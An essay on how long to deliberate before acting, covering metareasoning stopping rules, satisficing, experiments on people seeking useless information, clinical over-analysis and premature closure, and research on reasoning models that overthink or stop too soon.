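Finding the best plan for all one's future thinking is itself a long calculation. A common shortcut is to value each possible step of thinking as if it were the last, and to stop when no single step is worth the time it takes. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used this rule in a program that plays the board game Othello. They called the assumption behind it "untenable in general", but their program easily beat one that used a standard search method, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

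The choice between A and B shows how the rule can fail. Suppose thinking about B takes two steps, each of which reduces the payoff by 0.3. The first step will move the estimate of B from 9 to either 10 or 8, with equal chance. The second will show whether B is worth 12 or 6. The chance of 12 is two thirds if the estimate rose to 10, and one third if it fell to 8.

After the first step, B can at best equal A, so that step alone cannot improve the choice. Someone following the one-step rule therefore chooses A immediately. But the two steps together gain 1 and cost only 0.6, so she should have taken both. Like the first swab for the patient at 0.7, the first step is worth taking only because a second may follow it.

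*Learning to select computations* gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that needed it would do serious harm. One computer simulation may not convince her that a city is safe, but two or more might.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove two results about when to trust the rule, assuming that every step takes the same effort. If the rule recommends more thinking, the best policy also continues, so the rule can err only by stopping too soon. If the rule recommends stopping now, and would still do so whatever further thinking revealed, stopping is right. The two-step example doesn't meet this second condition, because the rule would recommend the second step after the first.

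The simplest repair is to value a longer stretch of thinking as a unit, as Horvitz's definition allows. Together, the two steps are worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the reasoner continues. Hay and colleagues propose another repair, the "blinkered" policy. It considers one option at a time and works out the best plan, assuming that all further thinking will be about that option. It can look many steps ahead, but it relies on each computation affecting the value of only one option. This condition can fail when planning a journey, for example, because discovering that a bridge is closed changes the value of every route that crosses it. *Learning to select computations* extends the blinkered policy to such cases by breaking the problem into successively smaller parts.

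*Learning to select computations* also proposes a method that learns from practice. The gain from the best course of thinking should be at least the gain from one step and at most the gain from perfect information, which are 0 and 1 in the example. A program can learn how much weight to give these two figures and an estimate of future costs. On a task that involved choosing among several options with unknown success rates, the learned policy achieved 99.1% of the best possible score. But Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, object that calculating the figures takes significant time and that the method doesn't work beyond small problems.

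The value of perfect information also limits how long thinking should last. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than this value divided by the cost of a step. In the example, the limit is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 steps. A particular run can be longer, though. Suppose someone is comparing an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and she simulates the second option to find out which. If she gets one success and one failure, she knows no more about the second option than when she started. She can't recover the cost of those simulations, so her reason for continuing is as strong as it was at first. In an unlucky run, she may spend more on deciding than the decision was worth, even though she followed the best policy.

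### The regress argument

All these rules require someone to estimate the value of thinking, which also takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, introduces the difficulty with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could just pick an amount. But she could also choose a method for working out the amount, or first consider how to choose a method, and so on. The argument that she can never choose rationally goes roughly as follows:

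1. Thinking has a cost, so a rational person thinks about a choice only for as long as it is worth it.
2. How long to think, and by what method, is therefore a further choice, which she can make well or badly.
3. To make any choice rationally, she must first think about it.
4. Thinking about the further choice also has a cost, so it raises another choice of the same kind, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series of thoughts before acting.

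It would follow that nobody with limited time can choose rationally. Stopping the series at any level looks arbitrary, because each new level corrects the description of the problem in the same way as the one before. But Thorstad points out that each added level makes the description look less like a problem anybody faces. He thinks a solution should explain which problem people do face, show that it normally has a rational answer, and make it believable that this is their problem.

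The third premise is the easiest to reject. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has chosen well how long to think, even though she didn't think about that choice. The main replies to the argument disagree about what makes such a choice rational.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people often satisfice, meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. In Thorstad's example, someone booking a hotel for a conference wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and comes with breakfast. She looks at hotels one at a time and books the first that qualifies. She doesn't have to estimate whether it's worth looking at another.

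She does need to set the standard, and where she sets it matters a great deal. Suppose the hotels' values to her are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and she loses 0.2 on the same scale for each one she considers.

| Lowest acceptable value | Hotels considered, on average | Average value of the hotel booked | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 9.75 | 5.75 |

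The best standard is 8. When the best hotel so far scores 8, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, by an average of 1 unit if it is, so the expected gain of 0.2 equals the cost. Satisficing with this standard is therefore the best possible rule for this problem. But finding the standard takes calculation, and the regress argument applies to that too. Simon's answer was that standards adjust with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are not. This adjustment needs no calculation, although someone in an unfamiliar city may start with a poor standard.

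Satisficing can also lead to choices that look foolish. The person in Thorstad's example would reject an excellent hotel at $100 because it is six miles away, and might then book a barely acceptable one at almost $150. She would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out. Simon held that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense when it results from appropriate deliberation, so the booking would be rational if satisficing was a sensible method.

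Thorstad objects that this judges the method and the act together. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. The evidence suggests that they are aware they might be wrong, so their mistake may not come from how they monitor their thinking. Thorstad recommends assessing the method and the act separately, so that one can say that satisficing was a reasonable way to choose a hotel and that the hotel was a bad choice. This seems right to me about the hotel case, and it removes the need to trace every sensible act back through an endless series of sensible deliberations.

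### Habits and cheap approximations

Another reply is that people can decide in advance how long to think. With the three-hour limit for possible sepsis, for example, the doctor at the bedside doesn't have to work out how long to investigate. An hour spent devising a rule that people use a thousand times adds only 3.6 seconds to each decision. Horvitz and colleagues suggest preparing rules in advance when an on-the-spot calculation of the value of thinking would use up much of the gain.

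*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) develops this idea for computers. Russell and Subramanian argue that no real system can be perfectly rational, and propose building agents whose programs do as well as any program could on the same machine. The program doesn't have to justify each step while it runs.

The designer must also decide how long to spend looking for the program, which only moves the problem to an earlier time. But this regress doesn't have to go on forever, because a good habit can come from evolution, imitation or trial and error without anyone deliberating about it. However, a habit suits the conditions in which it developed. A chess player who has learned to move quickly in familiar positions may move just as quickly in an unfamiliar one that needs more thought.

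Another reply is that deciding how long to think does reduce the value of the result, but the loss can be tiny. In Horvitz and Breese's example, calculating the best stopping time takes 0.01 seconds. At 0.04 units a second, the loss is 0.0004 units, while the whole process is worth 0.23. Thinking about whether to skip that calculation could save at most 0.0004 units, so there is no point in starting. However, the reasoner must already know how quickly her answer will improve, and she usually has to learn this from earlier problems, so this reply depends partly on the one about habits.

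Some theorists accept the endless series and try to prove that it settles down. Thorstad describes proofs that the levels eventually converge on a single problem, or that rational choice at every level above some point leads to the same act. These proofs could show that a rational act exists, but they model people as responding to very long or infinite chains of decisions. Thorstad considers this far from the situation of anyone with limited time.

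### How hard it is to control thinking perfectly

The reply that the added effort is tiny works only if a good enough calculation takes little computation. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that finding the best way to control thinking is hard in general, even in quite simple settings. Two of their results are NP-hardness results, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

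Conitzer and Sandholm's first problem is how to divide thinking time between several tasks. For example, a newspaper has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save by spending any amount of computing time on each. With five hours, it can save 2.5 units by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should instead spend all six on the third city and save 4. They show that this problem is NP-hard, though they mention that fast methods may exist when the numbers are small.

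Dividing time between tasks is easy if every task has steadily diminishing returns, because you can spend each minute on the task that gains most from it. But real programs often need time to set up before they produce anything, and they may start improving again after switching methods.

Their second problem is choosing which options to evaluate when time is limited, and this is also NP-hard. Suppose a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, but has time for only two tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold would be better, so it should test for gold next. If it doesn't, it should test for copper instead.

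Conitzer and Sandholm regard their third result as the most significant. In it, a robot has reached a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but a mistake would destroy the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen for it to land, or look for a way round.

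If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something, then choose the second test based on what it hears. This gives an expected value of 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests gives at most 1/3. The best first test therefore depends on how many will follow, and a one-step rule would choose the wrong one. In general, this problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

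The robots are gathering evidence, but the same mathematics applies when each test is a calculation. Conitzer and Sandholm say their results are not an argument against reasoning about how to reason. The results concern methods that must find the best answer in every case, so they do not rule out approximations or exact methods that are usually fast. But nobody can assume that the ideal stopping rule will be easy to calculate, so the answer to the regress has to rely on rules that are good but not perfect.

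Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, study repeated choices between options with unknown success rates, like a row of slot machines. The number of possible states of planning grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so checking them all is impractical. They prove that, in this task, further thinking is wasteful unless it changes the next choice. Most of the situations one might plan for will never arise, and one can think about the others when they do. This lets a program ignore most possible lines of thought, though its solutions are still approximate.

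### How people and machines plan

Frederick Callaway and colleagues tested how closely people's planning matches an optimal rule in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022). Participants planned a path through a network of places with hidden gains and losses. Because thinking is hard to observe, the researchers had participants use a mouse to reveal the value of each place they wanted to consider. Each look had a cost, so participants had to decide where to look and when to stop and move.

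Callaway and colleagues compared people with a model that looks further ahead than the one-step rule. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) explains that the model takes into account the future computations that each computation makes possible. People changed how they planned to suit the problem, and their behaviour broadly matched the optimal model, but not any single simple strategy. They also departed from the model in systematic ways, which the researchers thought might reflect mental limits that it left out. Revealing a number with a mouse is strictly a way of gathering evidence, so the experiment supports claims about private thought only if people ration thinking and evidence-gathering in similar ways.

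Researchers have also trained language models to limit their reasoning. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method that rewards a model for reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely and penalizes it for the length of that reasoning. The trained models wrote less for easy problems and more for hard ones. Oh and Gobet themselves propose that a model should judge a problem's difficulty before it begins to answer, but they have not tested this.

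Budd and colleagues trained a controller that decides when and where a simulated robot should stop to plan. In one test, the robot crosses an area where radiation levels vary, and it receives a dose both while planning and while moving. In another, a vehicle can aim for a nearby finish line that may be blocked or a more distant one that takes more planning to reach. It can find out whether the nearer line is blocked only by going there, so it should put off the detailed planning until it knows it needs the longer route.

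They trained the controller on 10,000 problems of each type and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They measured excess cost, meaning the cost above that of a perfect plan found instantly.

| Controller | Excess cost, blocked finish line | Excess cost, radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, can plan along the way | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One-step rule, can plan along the way | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| Learned, plans only at the start | 1.30 | 2.9 |

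Excess costs are scaled so that the learned controller's average in each test is 1.0. The one-step rule did particularly badly with radiation because it compares only the benefit and cost of planning at the current location, and does not account for the chance that the cost will be lower a little further on. In one run, the learned controller planned briefly at the start, moved to a place with little radiation and planned for longer there. It then paused only once more in the 80-step journey.

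This robot has good reason to think about choices it will not face for some time, although Godara and Alemán's theorem implies that such thinking should wait. The theorem assumes that the downside of thinking is the same whenever one does it, so putting it off is safe. When the downside will be greater later, as it is for a surgeon once the patient starts bleeding, it makes sense to do more of the thinking in advance.

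Budd and colleagues chose their two tests to show the advantages of planning along the way, so the figures don't show how large those advantages would be elsewhere. Their method also needs many similar problems to train on and an accurate model of the robot's surroundings. The controller can use a safe place on the robot's path to think, but it cannot send the robot out of its way to reach one.

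## Stopping too late and stopping too early

Over-analysis means continuing to analyse a problem when the expected benefit doesn't justify the time and effort. Premature closure means settling on an answer when further analysis would still have been worthwhile. Both depend on what the person could reasonably expect at the time, so the outcome alone cannot show that they made either mistake.

Suppose a hundred patients with sore throats each have a 4% probability of infection. At that probability swabbing isn't worthwhile, even if the doctor can repeat the swabs, so she should send everyone home, although about four of the patients are infected. If one of the four comes back seriously ill, the doctor will wish she had tested that patient, but she still stopped at the right time. Swabbing all hundred and repeating each positive swab would have found about three of the four infections but left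 the group about 6 units worse off overall. It would have been over-analysis, even though those three patients would have been glad of the swabs.

Now suppose she sends a hundred patients home without a swab or a drug, though each has a 30% probability of infection. She has stopped much too early, because testing them would have been worth 1.68 units per patient. But about 70 of them are not infected, so most of the time nothing goes wrong and nobody notices the mistake.

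One person can make both mistakes at once. A doctor who orders a third swab to confirm a streptococcal infection but never considers whether the patient might have glandular fever has spent too much time on one possibility and too little on the others.

### Paying to wait

L. J. Savage illustrated his "sure-thing principle" with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if the Republican won and also if the Democrat won, so he should buy without waiting for the election. The doctor whose patient had a 0.7 probability of infection could skip a single swab for the same reason.

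In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) tested whether people follow this principle. Participants imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and been offered a very cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii, with the offer expiring the next day. They could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open a day longer. *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (2008) reports that 54% of those who knew they had passed bought the holiday, as did 57% of those who knew they had failed, but only 32% of those who did not know their result.

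Tversky and Shafir suggest that people buy for different reasons in the two cases. Someone who has passed can go to celebrate, and someone who has failed can go to console herself. Someone who doesn't know whether she passed has no clear reason to go, so she puts off the decision, even if she would go either way.

These percentages come from different groups of people, which weakens the argument. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, imagine a population in which half would take a gamble only if they had won the previous one and half only if they had lost it. Half the population accepts after learning either result, and nobody accepts without knowing the result, yet nobody has broken the sure-thing principle. They prove that group figures show a violation only if the share who act without knowing falls outside certain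 limits. The lower limit is the sum of the two shares who act when they know, minus 100%. For the Hawaii holiday it is 54 + 57 − 100 = 11%, and 32% is well above that. The figures would therefore fit a population in which many people wanted the holiday only after passing and many others only after failing, all of whom had good reason to pay the $5, though that mixture seems unlikely.

The holiday result has held up in replication. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated the study with 890 people online and found a slightly larger effect than the original. They also had some participants answer every version of the question, and the results were very similar. Another problem from the 1992 paper, in which people decide whether to repeat a bet before learning if they won the first one, did not replicate clearly. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction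 Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, mention that other researchers had also had difficulty with it. The bet gives people no chance to wait for information, so its failure to replicate clearly matters less here than the holiday result.

### Useless information that changes the choice

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, asked what people do with such information once they have it. In one scenario, students considered an interesting course that would not run again before they graduated. When they knew that a less popular professor would teach it, 82% registered, and in a separate group who knew that an excellent professor would teach it, everyone did. By Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's reasoning, the professor's identity could therefore affect the choice of at most 18%. Yet when students could register at once or wait a day to find out who would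 teach, 56% waited.

Waiting carried no penalty in this scenario, so it was not yet over-analysis. Good's theorem even implies that an ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse by waiting. But of the 56% who waited and then learned that the less popular professor would be teaching, nearly half decided not to register. In total, 71% registered, compared with 82% of those who had known from the start.

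Bastardi and Shafir ran the same comparison on other choices. Both groups ended up with the same information, but one had it from the start and the other could wait for it.

| Choice | Knew from the start | Could wait | Share who waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register for a course with the less popular professor | 82% | 71% | 56% |
| Admit a college applicant with a B average | 57% | 46% | 74% |
| Approve a mortgage for someone with an unpaid $5,000 debt | 29% | 56% | 75% |
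| Buy a cheap CD player despite a $90 repair bill | 91% | 55% | 69% |
| Enter a raffle in which the winner pays $30 for a tape player | 57% | 23% | 32% |
| Accept $2 when another player keeps $8 | 80% | 65% | 43% |

They argue that people wait for information because it seems relevant, without checking whether it would change their choice. After waiting, people assume the information must have mattered and choose accordingly. For example, a student who waited to find out whether she would get the excellent professor learns that she won't, and concludes that she shouldn't register.

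The mortgage scenario shows this most clearly. Some participants waited to find out whether the applicant's debt was $5,000 or $25,000. When it turned out to be $5,000, 72% of them approved the loan. In another version the debt might have been $1,000 or $5,000, and only 29% of those who waited approved the loan when it turned out to be $5,000. In a third, the alternative was a $25,000 debt that was only a week overdue, so it wasn't obvious which was worse, and 51% approved. In all three cases the applicant had owed $5,000 for three months. A debt that the applicant turned out not to have should make no difference, so at least some of these decisions were distorted. In the other scenarios, people chose differently after waiting, but the comparison doesn't show whether the immediate or the later choice was better.

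Participants may have taken a hint from the question, since mentioning that the repair bill is uncertain may suggest that it ought to matter. To test this, Bastardi and Shafir wrote a version that raised the uncertainty and settled it before anyone could choose. In that version 75% bought the CD player, compared with 91% of those who knew about the bill from the start and 55% of those who could wait. The hint may therefore explain a little under half of the drop from 91% to 55%. In another version people could postpone the decision because the shops had already closed. About as many did so (70%), but roughly three quarters of them then bought the CD player, compared with 42% of those who had waited to learn about the bill. Delay by itself evidently deterred people less than waiting for the answer did.

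Bastardi and Shafir also tried a version in which the repair would cost either $90 or $180. Someone who would buy the CD player if the repair were free but not if it cost $90 would not buy it at $180 either, so she would have no reason to wait. If the two groups had similar preferences, and the roughly 70% who waited in the original version were all like her, only about 30% should have waited in this one, but 92% did.

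The studies in the last two rows of the table used real stakes. The raffle study had only 45 students, so its result depends on the handful who waited. The $2 study had 133. One player proposed how to split $10, and the other could accept the split or veto it, which left both with nothing. Most people who waited and then learned they had been offered $2 instead of $5 vetoed the offer. They gave up real money, though a person who vetoes an unfair split may get something she values more than $2.

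If seeking a fact makes people give it too much weight, even free information can leave them worse off. The trainee also gave negative swabs too much weight, but for a different reason. Both errors come after the result, so deciding in advance what to do after each possible result should help.

### Paying for confidence

Tversky and Shafir report that people follow the sure-thing principle once someone makes them aware of what they would choose in each case. This suggests that asking people about each case is a simple remedy for over-analysis. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, found that the remedy works less well when people only want to feel surer.

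In one experiment, a $20 prize was hidden in box A or box B. In one state of the world it was certainly in A, and in the other there was a 60% chance that it was in A. Box A was therefore the better choice in both states, but participants could pay 50 cents to learn the state before choosing. Of 23 people, 18 paid (78%). A second group first stated which box they would choose in each state, and 11 of 21 still paid (52%). A third group chose a box before being offered the information, and only one of 21 paid for it.

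If people paid because they had not thought ahead, stating their choices first should have stopped them. If they paid out of curiosity, they should still have been curious after choosing. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident when they decide. In another treatment, most of those who paid wanted to know whether they were in the worst state rather than whether they were in the best. The groups were small, so the fall from 78% to 52% could be due to chance, and thinking ahead may help a good deal or hardly at all.

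If this explanation is right, paying isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone may value the feeling of confidence at more than 50 cents. But when a doctor orders a swab to reassure herself, the patient bears the discomfort and perhaps the bill. The doctor's reassurance may be worth something, but the patient would probably value it much less than finding out what is wrong.

### Clinicians who look for more

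Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla tested clinicians in the same way in *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information* (2001). They sent surveys to 171 dialysis nurses, 461 urologists and 574 academic physicians. One version of each scenario gave clinicians all the facts at once, while in the other they obtained one fact later. The nurses considered whether to donate a kidney. Of those who knew from the start that they were a suitable match, 44% were willing, compared with 65% of those who first decided to have the test and then learned that they were suitable.

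The 65% and 44% figures come only from the 171 nurses and concern a personal decision rather than a patient's treatment. Redelmeier and colleagues found similar differences when the urologists considered surgery for prostate cancer and the physicians considered emergency care for chest pain. These are survey answers, so they show that looking for a fact can change what clinicians say they would do, but not how often this harms patients.

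In a related 1995 study by Redelmeier and Shafir, 72% of family physicians would prescribe a drug for a patient with osteoarthritis when there was one to consider, but only 53% when there were two. A newer trial contradicts this finding. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993), which contains the theory behind it, proposes that people look for a good reason to choose, and search further or keep things as they are when no option gives them one. Adding a second good option could therefore make someone less likely to choose either.

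*More options, more action* (Collins, 2025) describes the new trial, which Collins co-authored. Gemma Altinger and colleagues showed 402 primary care physicians alerts that suggested alternatives to a patient's current care plan. With one suitable alternative, 44% of the physicians switched, compared with 62% when there were two or more. The earlier result would lead one to expect the opposite. But the earlier physicians were choosing whether to start a drug, while the later ones were choosing whether to replace an existing plan. The new trial also didn't test the effect of seeking missing information, so it doesn't affect the kidney result. Still, the trial makes it less safe to assume that hard choices generally cause doctors to put off acting.

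Appointment records can show whether doctors stop investigating sooner or later for reasons unconnected with the patient. In *Challenging Encounters and Within-Physician Practice Variability*, Chodick, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) used data from a large Israeli health organisation to study what primary care doctors did after seeing someone who had just received a cancer diagnosis. They compared visits around 5,368 such appointments with visits around similar appointments by the same doctors on other dates. Doctors normally ordered at least one common test in about 27% of visits, and this rose by 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%, just after they saw the cancer patient. The effect lasted about an hour, and the tests included some that had nothing to do with cancer.

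Patients chose their own appointment times without knowing who else the doctor was seeing, so those who came later were probably no sicker. A patient's need for a test shouldn't depend on who the doctor saw before her. Either the doctors ordered too many tests in that hour or they normally order too few, and the data can't show which. The extra tests went mainly to patients whom other doctors would also have been inclined to test. If these patients were borderline cases for testing, either mistake did little harm.

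### Premature closure in studies of diagnostic error

In most of the experiments above, people looked for too much information, whereas studies of diagnostic error tend to find that doctors stopped too soon. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 errors, of which 90 injured the patient and 33 ended in death. It found cognitive causes in 74% of the cases and organisational causes, such as poor communication, in 65%, and many cases had both. The most common cognitive cause was premature closure. Doctors went wrong more often because they put the facts together badly than because they gathered them badly or lacked medical knowledge.

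This doesn't mean that doctors in general stop too soon, because Graber and colleagues studied only cases in which the diagnosis was wrong. Their sample leaves out every doctor who stopped early and was right. In the earlier example, the doctor was right to send home a hundred patients who each had a 4% chance of infection. If reviewers saw only the four who were infected, they would find that she had tested none of them.

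The definition is also different. Graber and colleagues use "premature closure" for a failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Nearly every wrong diagnosis that a doctor acts on will seem to fit this definition, since she either stopped considering the right answer or never thought of it. To show that she stopped too soon for a stopping rule's purposes, reviewers would also need to know how likely the alternative seemed at the time, what a further test would have cost and what else she could have done with the time.

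Reviewers who know the outcome find it hard to judge fairly whether someone stopped too early or too late. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the care was the same. Describing the injury as permanent reduced the share who called the care appropriate by about 30 percentage points.

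Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, found a similar effect for cognitive errors. Physicians with an interest in diagnostic error read accounts of how a doctor had worked through a case. They identified about twice as many biases when the ending implied that the doctor's diagnosis was wrong as when it implied that she was right. They also disagreed about which biases were present. If experts see premature closure mainly when they already know that the diagnosis was wrong, its frequency in reviews of errors is weak evidence of how often doctors commit it.

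A controlled experiment avoids the problem because researchers choose the cases and instructions. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, had trainee doctors diagnose written cases, and told some to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group spent about 20 seconds longer on each case, but both groups diagnosed about 45% correctly. Telling doctors to think for longer about the same facts did not help, at least when they spent only about 20 seconds more. More than half the diagnoses were wrong, so the trainees had room to improve, but they may have needed more knowledge or a further test rather than more time. The experiment doesn't show that premature closure is rare, because a doctor who asked what else could explain the symptoms might do better than one who only went more slowly.

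The evidence therefore shows that some doctors stop too soon, with terrible results, but not whether this is more common than over-analysis. Unnecessary tests are even less likely to be noticed, because a patient who has a pointless swab rarely complains and no committee reviews her case. To compare the two, researchers would have to record doctors' probability estimates before the outcome was known, follow both patients who did well and those who did badly, and count the harm done by tests.

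### Language models that reason instead of looking

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files and running programs, and see their results. A "reasoning model" is one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 19 models, some of them reasoning models, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. An agent with a failing program can reason about what might be wrong, or run the program and see what happens. Each further step of reasoning delays that test, and any wrong assumption about the software carries over into later steps.

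Cuadron and colleagues define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the outside. They collected 4,018 runs by their abstract's count, or 3,908 by that of their results section, and describe three patterns:

- In "analysis paralysis", the model writes ever more elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- In "rogue actions", it meets an error and issues several commands at once, each of which depends on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first has worked. (The name has nothing to do with exceeding its permissions.)
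- In "premature disengagement", it ends the task because its reasoning predicts success or failure, without checking.

Only the first of these resembles over-analysis as defined here. Ending a task without an easy check is premature closure, and issuing commands without waiting for results also means gathering too little evidence. All three patterns involve the wrong kind of analysis, with too much thinking and too little evidence-gathering, so a model could show all of them without spending too long on the task overall.

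To measure this, another language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read each run, with no information about whether the repair had succeeded, and scored it from 0 to 10. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores closely matched the model's. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. In both groups, models with higher scores solved fewer tasks.

Cuadron and colleagues' overthinking score does not measure how much a model reasons. OpenAI's o1 averaged 2.8 at low reasoning effort and 2.4 at high effort. More reasoning went with slightly less overthinking, perhaps because better reasoning also helps a model identify when to run a test.

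Cuadron and colleagues then ran o1 several times at low effort on each task and kept the run with the lowest score.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Lower-scoring of two runs at low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Lowest-scoring of three runs at low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One run at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Choosing at random between two low-effort runs would solve 21.0% of tasks on average, so the score helps pick out the runs that succeed. But the abstract's claim that the two-run method improves performance by almost 30% while cutting costs by 43% uses two different baselines. The method solves 30% more tasks than a single low-effort run, at twice the cost. It is 43% cheaper than a high-effort run, but solves slightly fewer tasks. The $800 is exactly the price of two runs, so it excludes the cost of scoring.

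The link between overthinking and failure is mostly a correlation. A hard task could cause both, since a model whose repairs keep failing has more to plan and is less likely to succeed. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models turn to their own reasoning after repeated failures, which would mean that failure also leads to overthinking. Picking the run with the lower overthinking score would still work, because overthinking can predict failure without causing it.

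The closest thing to a direct test was having o1 call tools through a built-in format instead of writing commands as ordinary text. Its average score fell from 2.4 to 1.05, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. But the format may also have prevented simple mistakes in writing commands. On a different set of tasks, the same change raised o1's success rate only from 36% to 41%, and Cuadron and colleagues accept that it can't explain the whole improvement.

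The models are also old. They include o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers released in 2024 or early 2025 and have since replaced. The figures don't show how often current agents overthink, but a developer can still use the distinction between reasoning and looking to examine a newer agent's runs.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

To judge whether someone has analysed a problem for too long, we usually have to decide how much their time is worth. But if further reasoning makes the answer worse, it isn't worth doing even when the time has no other use. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. Some are simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. For example, a model might be told that someone has an apple and an orange, given a probability that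 the apple is a certain variety, and asked how many fruits there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often the irrelevant details affected their answers. OpenAI's models resisted these details better but were more likely to apply the solution to a well-known puzzle that the question only resembled.

In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some switched from a sensible predictor, such as hours of study, to a less important one. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning would do harm, so the harm they found doesn't show that longer reasoning is usually harmful. It helps on many mathematics and programming problems.

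When delay does no harm, an ideal reasoner could not expect to do worse by thinking longer, because she could always keep her first answer. These models do worse because the extra reasoning gives some details too much weight. People who wait for useless information seem to make a similar error, but the experiments measure different things. Bastardi and Shafir mostly compared choices that had no correct answer, while Gema and colleagues counted wrong answers. Norman and colleagues' study of trainee doctors is closer, since it also varied the time spent on fixed facts and measured accuracy. The extra time made no difference. But 20 seconds of a doctor's thought can't be measured on the same scale as thousands of words of a model's reasoning, so the results don't show whether people or models are more prone to over-analysis.

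Some questions can't be answered however long one reasons. Someone asked how far a train travels in three hours, without being told its speed, should say that the speed is missing or ask for it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary fact from mathematics problems. Reasoning models wrote far longer responses to these than to the complete problems, and often still didn't say that a fact was missing. Models without reasoning training gave shorter responses and identified the gap more often. The reasoning models often wrote early on that something might be missing, but continued trying out assumptions and repeating themselves.

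This is over-analysis on almost any estimate of the time and effort involved, because further computation adds almost nothing once it is clear which fact is missing. The remedy is to obtain the fact, as the doctor did when she rang her patient's previous surgery about penicillin. A model that has no way to ask for the fact can still name it, or give an answer that depends on it, such as "the distance is three times the hourly speed".

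Models can also abandon a line of reasoning too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often switched approaches before following one far enough, particularly when their final answer was wrong. Many of the wrong answers contained an earlier approach that would have worked. Making the models less likely to produce words that mark a change of approach improved their accuracy on difficult mathematics problems without retraining. The length of a response is therefore a poor sign of whether the model stopped at the right time, because a long response may contain ten approaches that were each dropped too early.

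### Ending the reasoning sooner

A fixed limit on length would cut off hard problems as readily as easy ones. A better signal would show whether the current answer is likely to be right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a small program to predict this from a reasoning model's internal activity each time the model reached an intermediate answer. Stopping when the program rated an answer likely enough to be right reduced the text the model wrote by 24%, with no loss of accuracy. The model had evidently kept writing after reaching answers it could already have given.

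The ventilator program could stop early in a similar way. But a full stopping rule would also depend on how serious an error would be, how much time and computing more reasoning would take, and whether that reasoning could still change the answer.

Developers can also train a model to keep its reasoning to a requested length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, rewarded a model both for correct answers and for using roughly the amount of reasoning specified in its instructions. A user can then ask for more or less reasoning on each problem, but she still has to judge which problems warrant more, often before she knows how hard they are.

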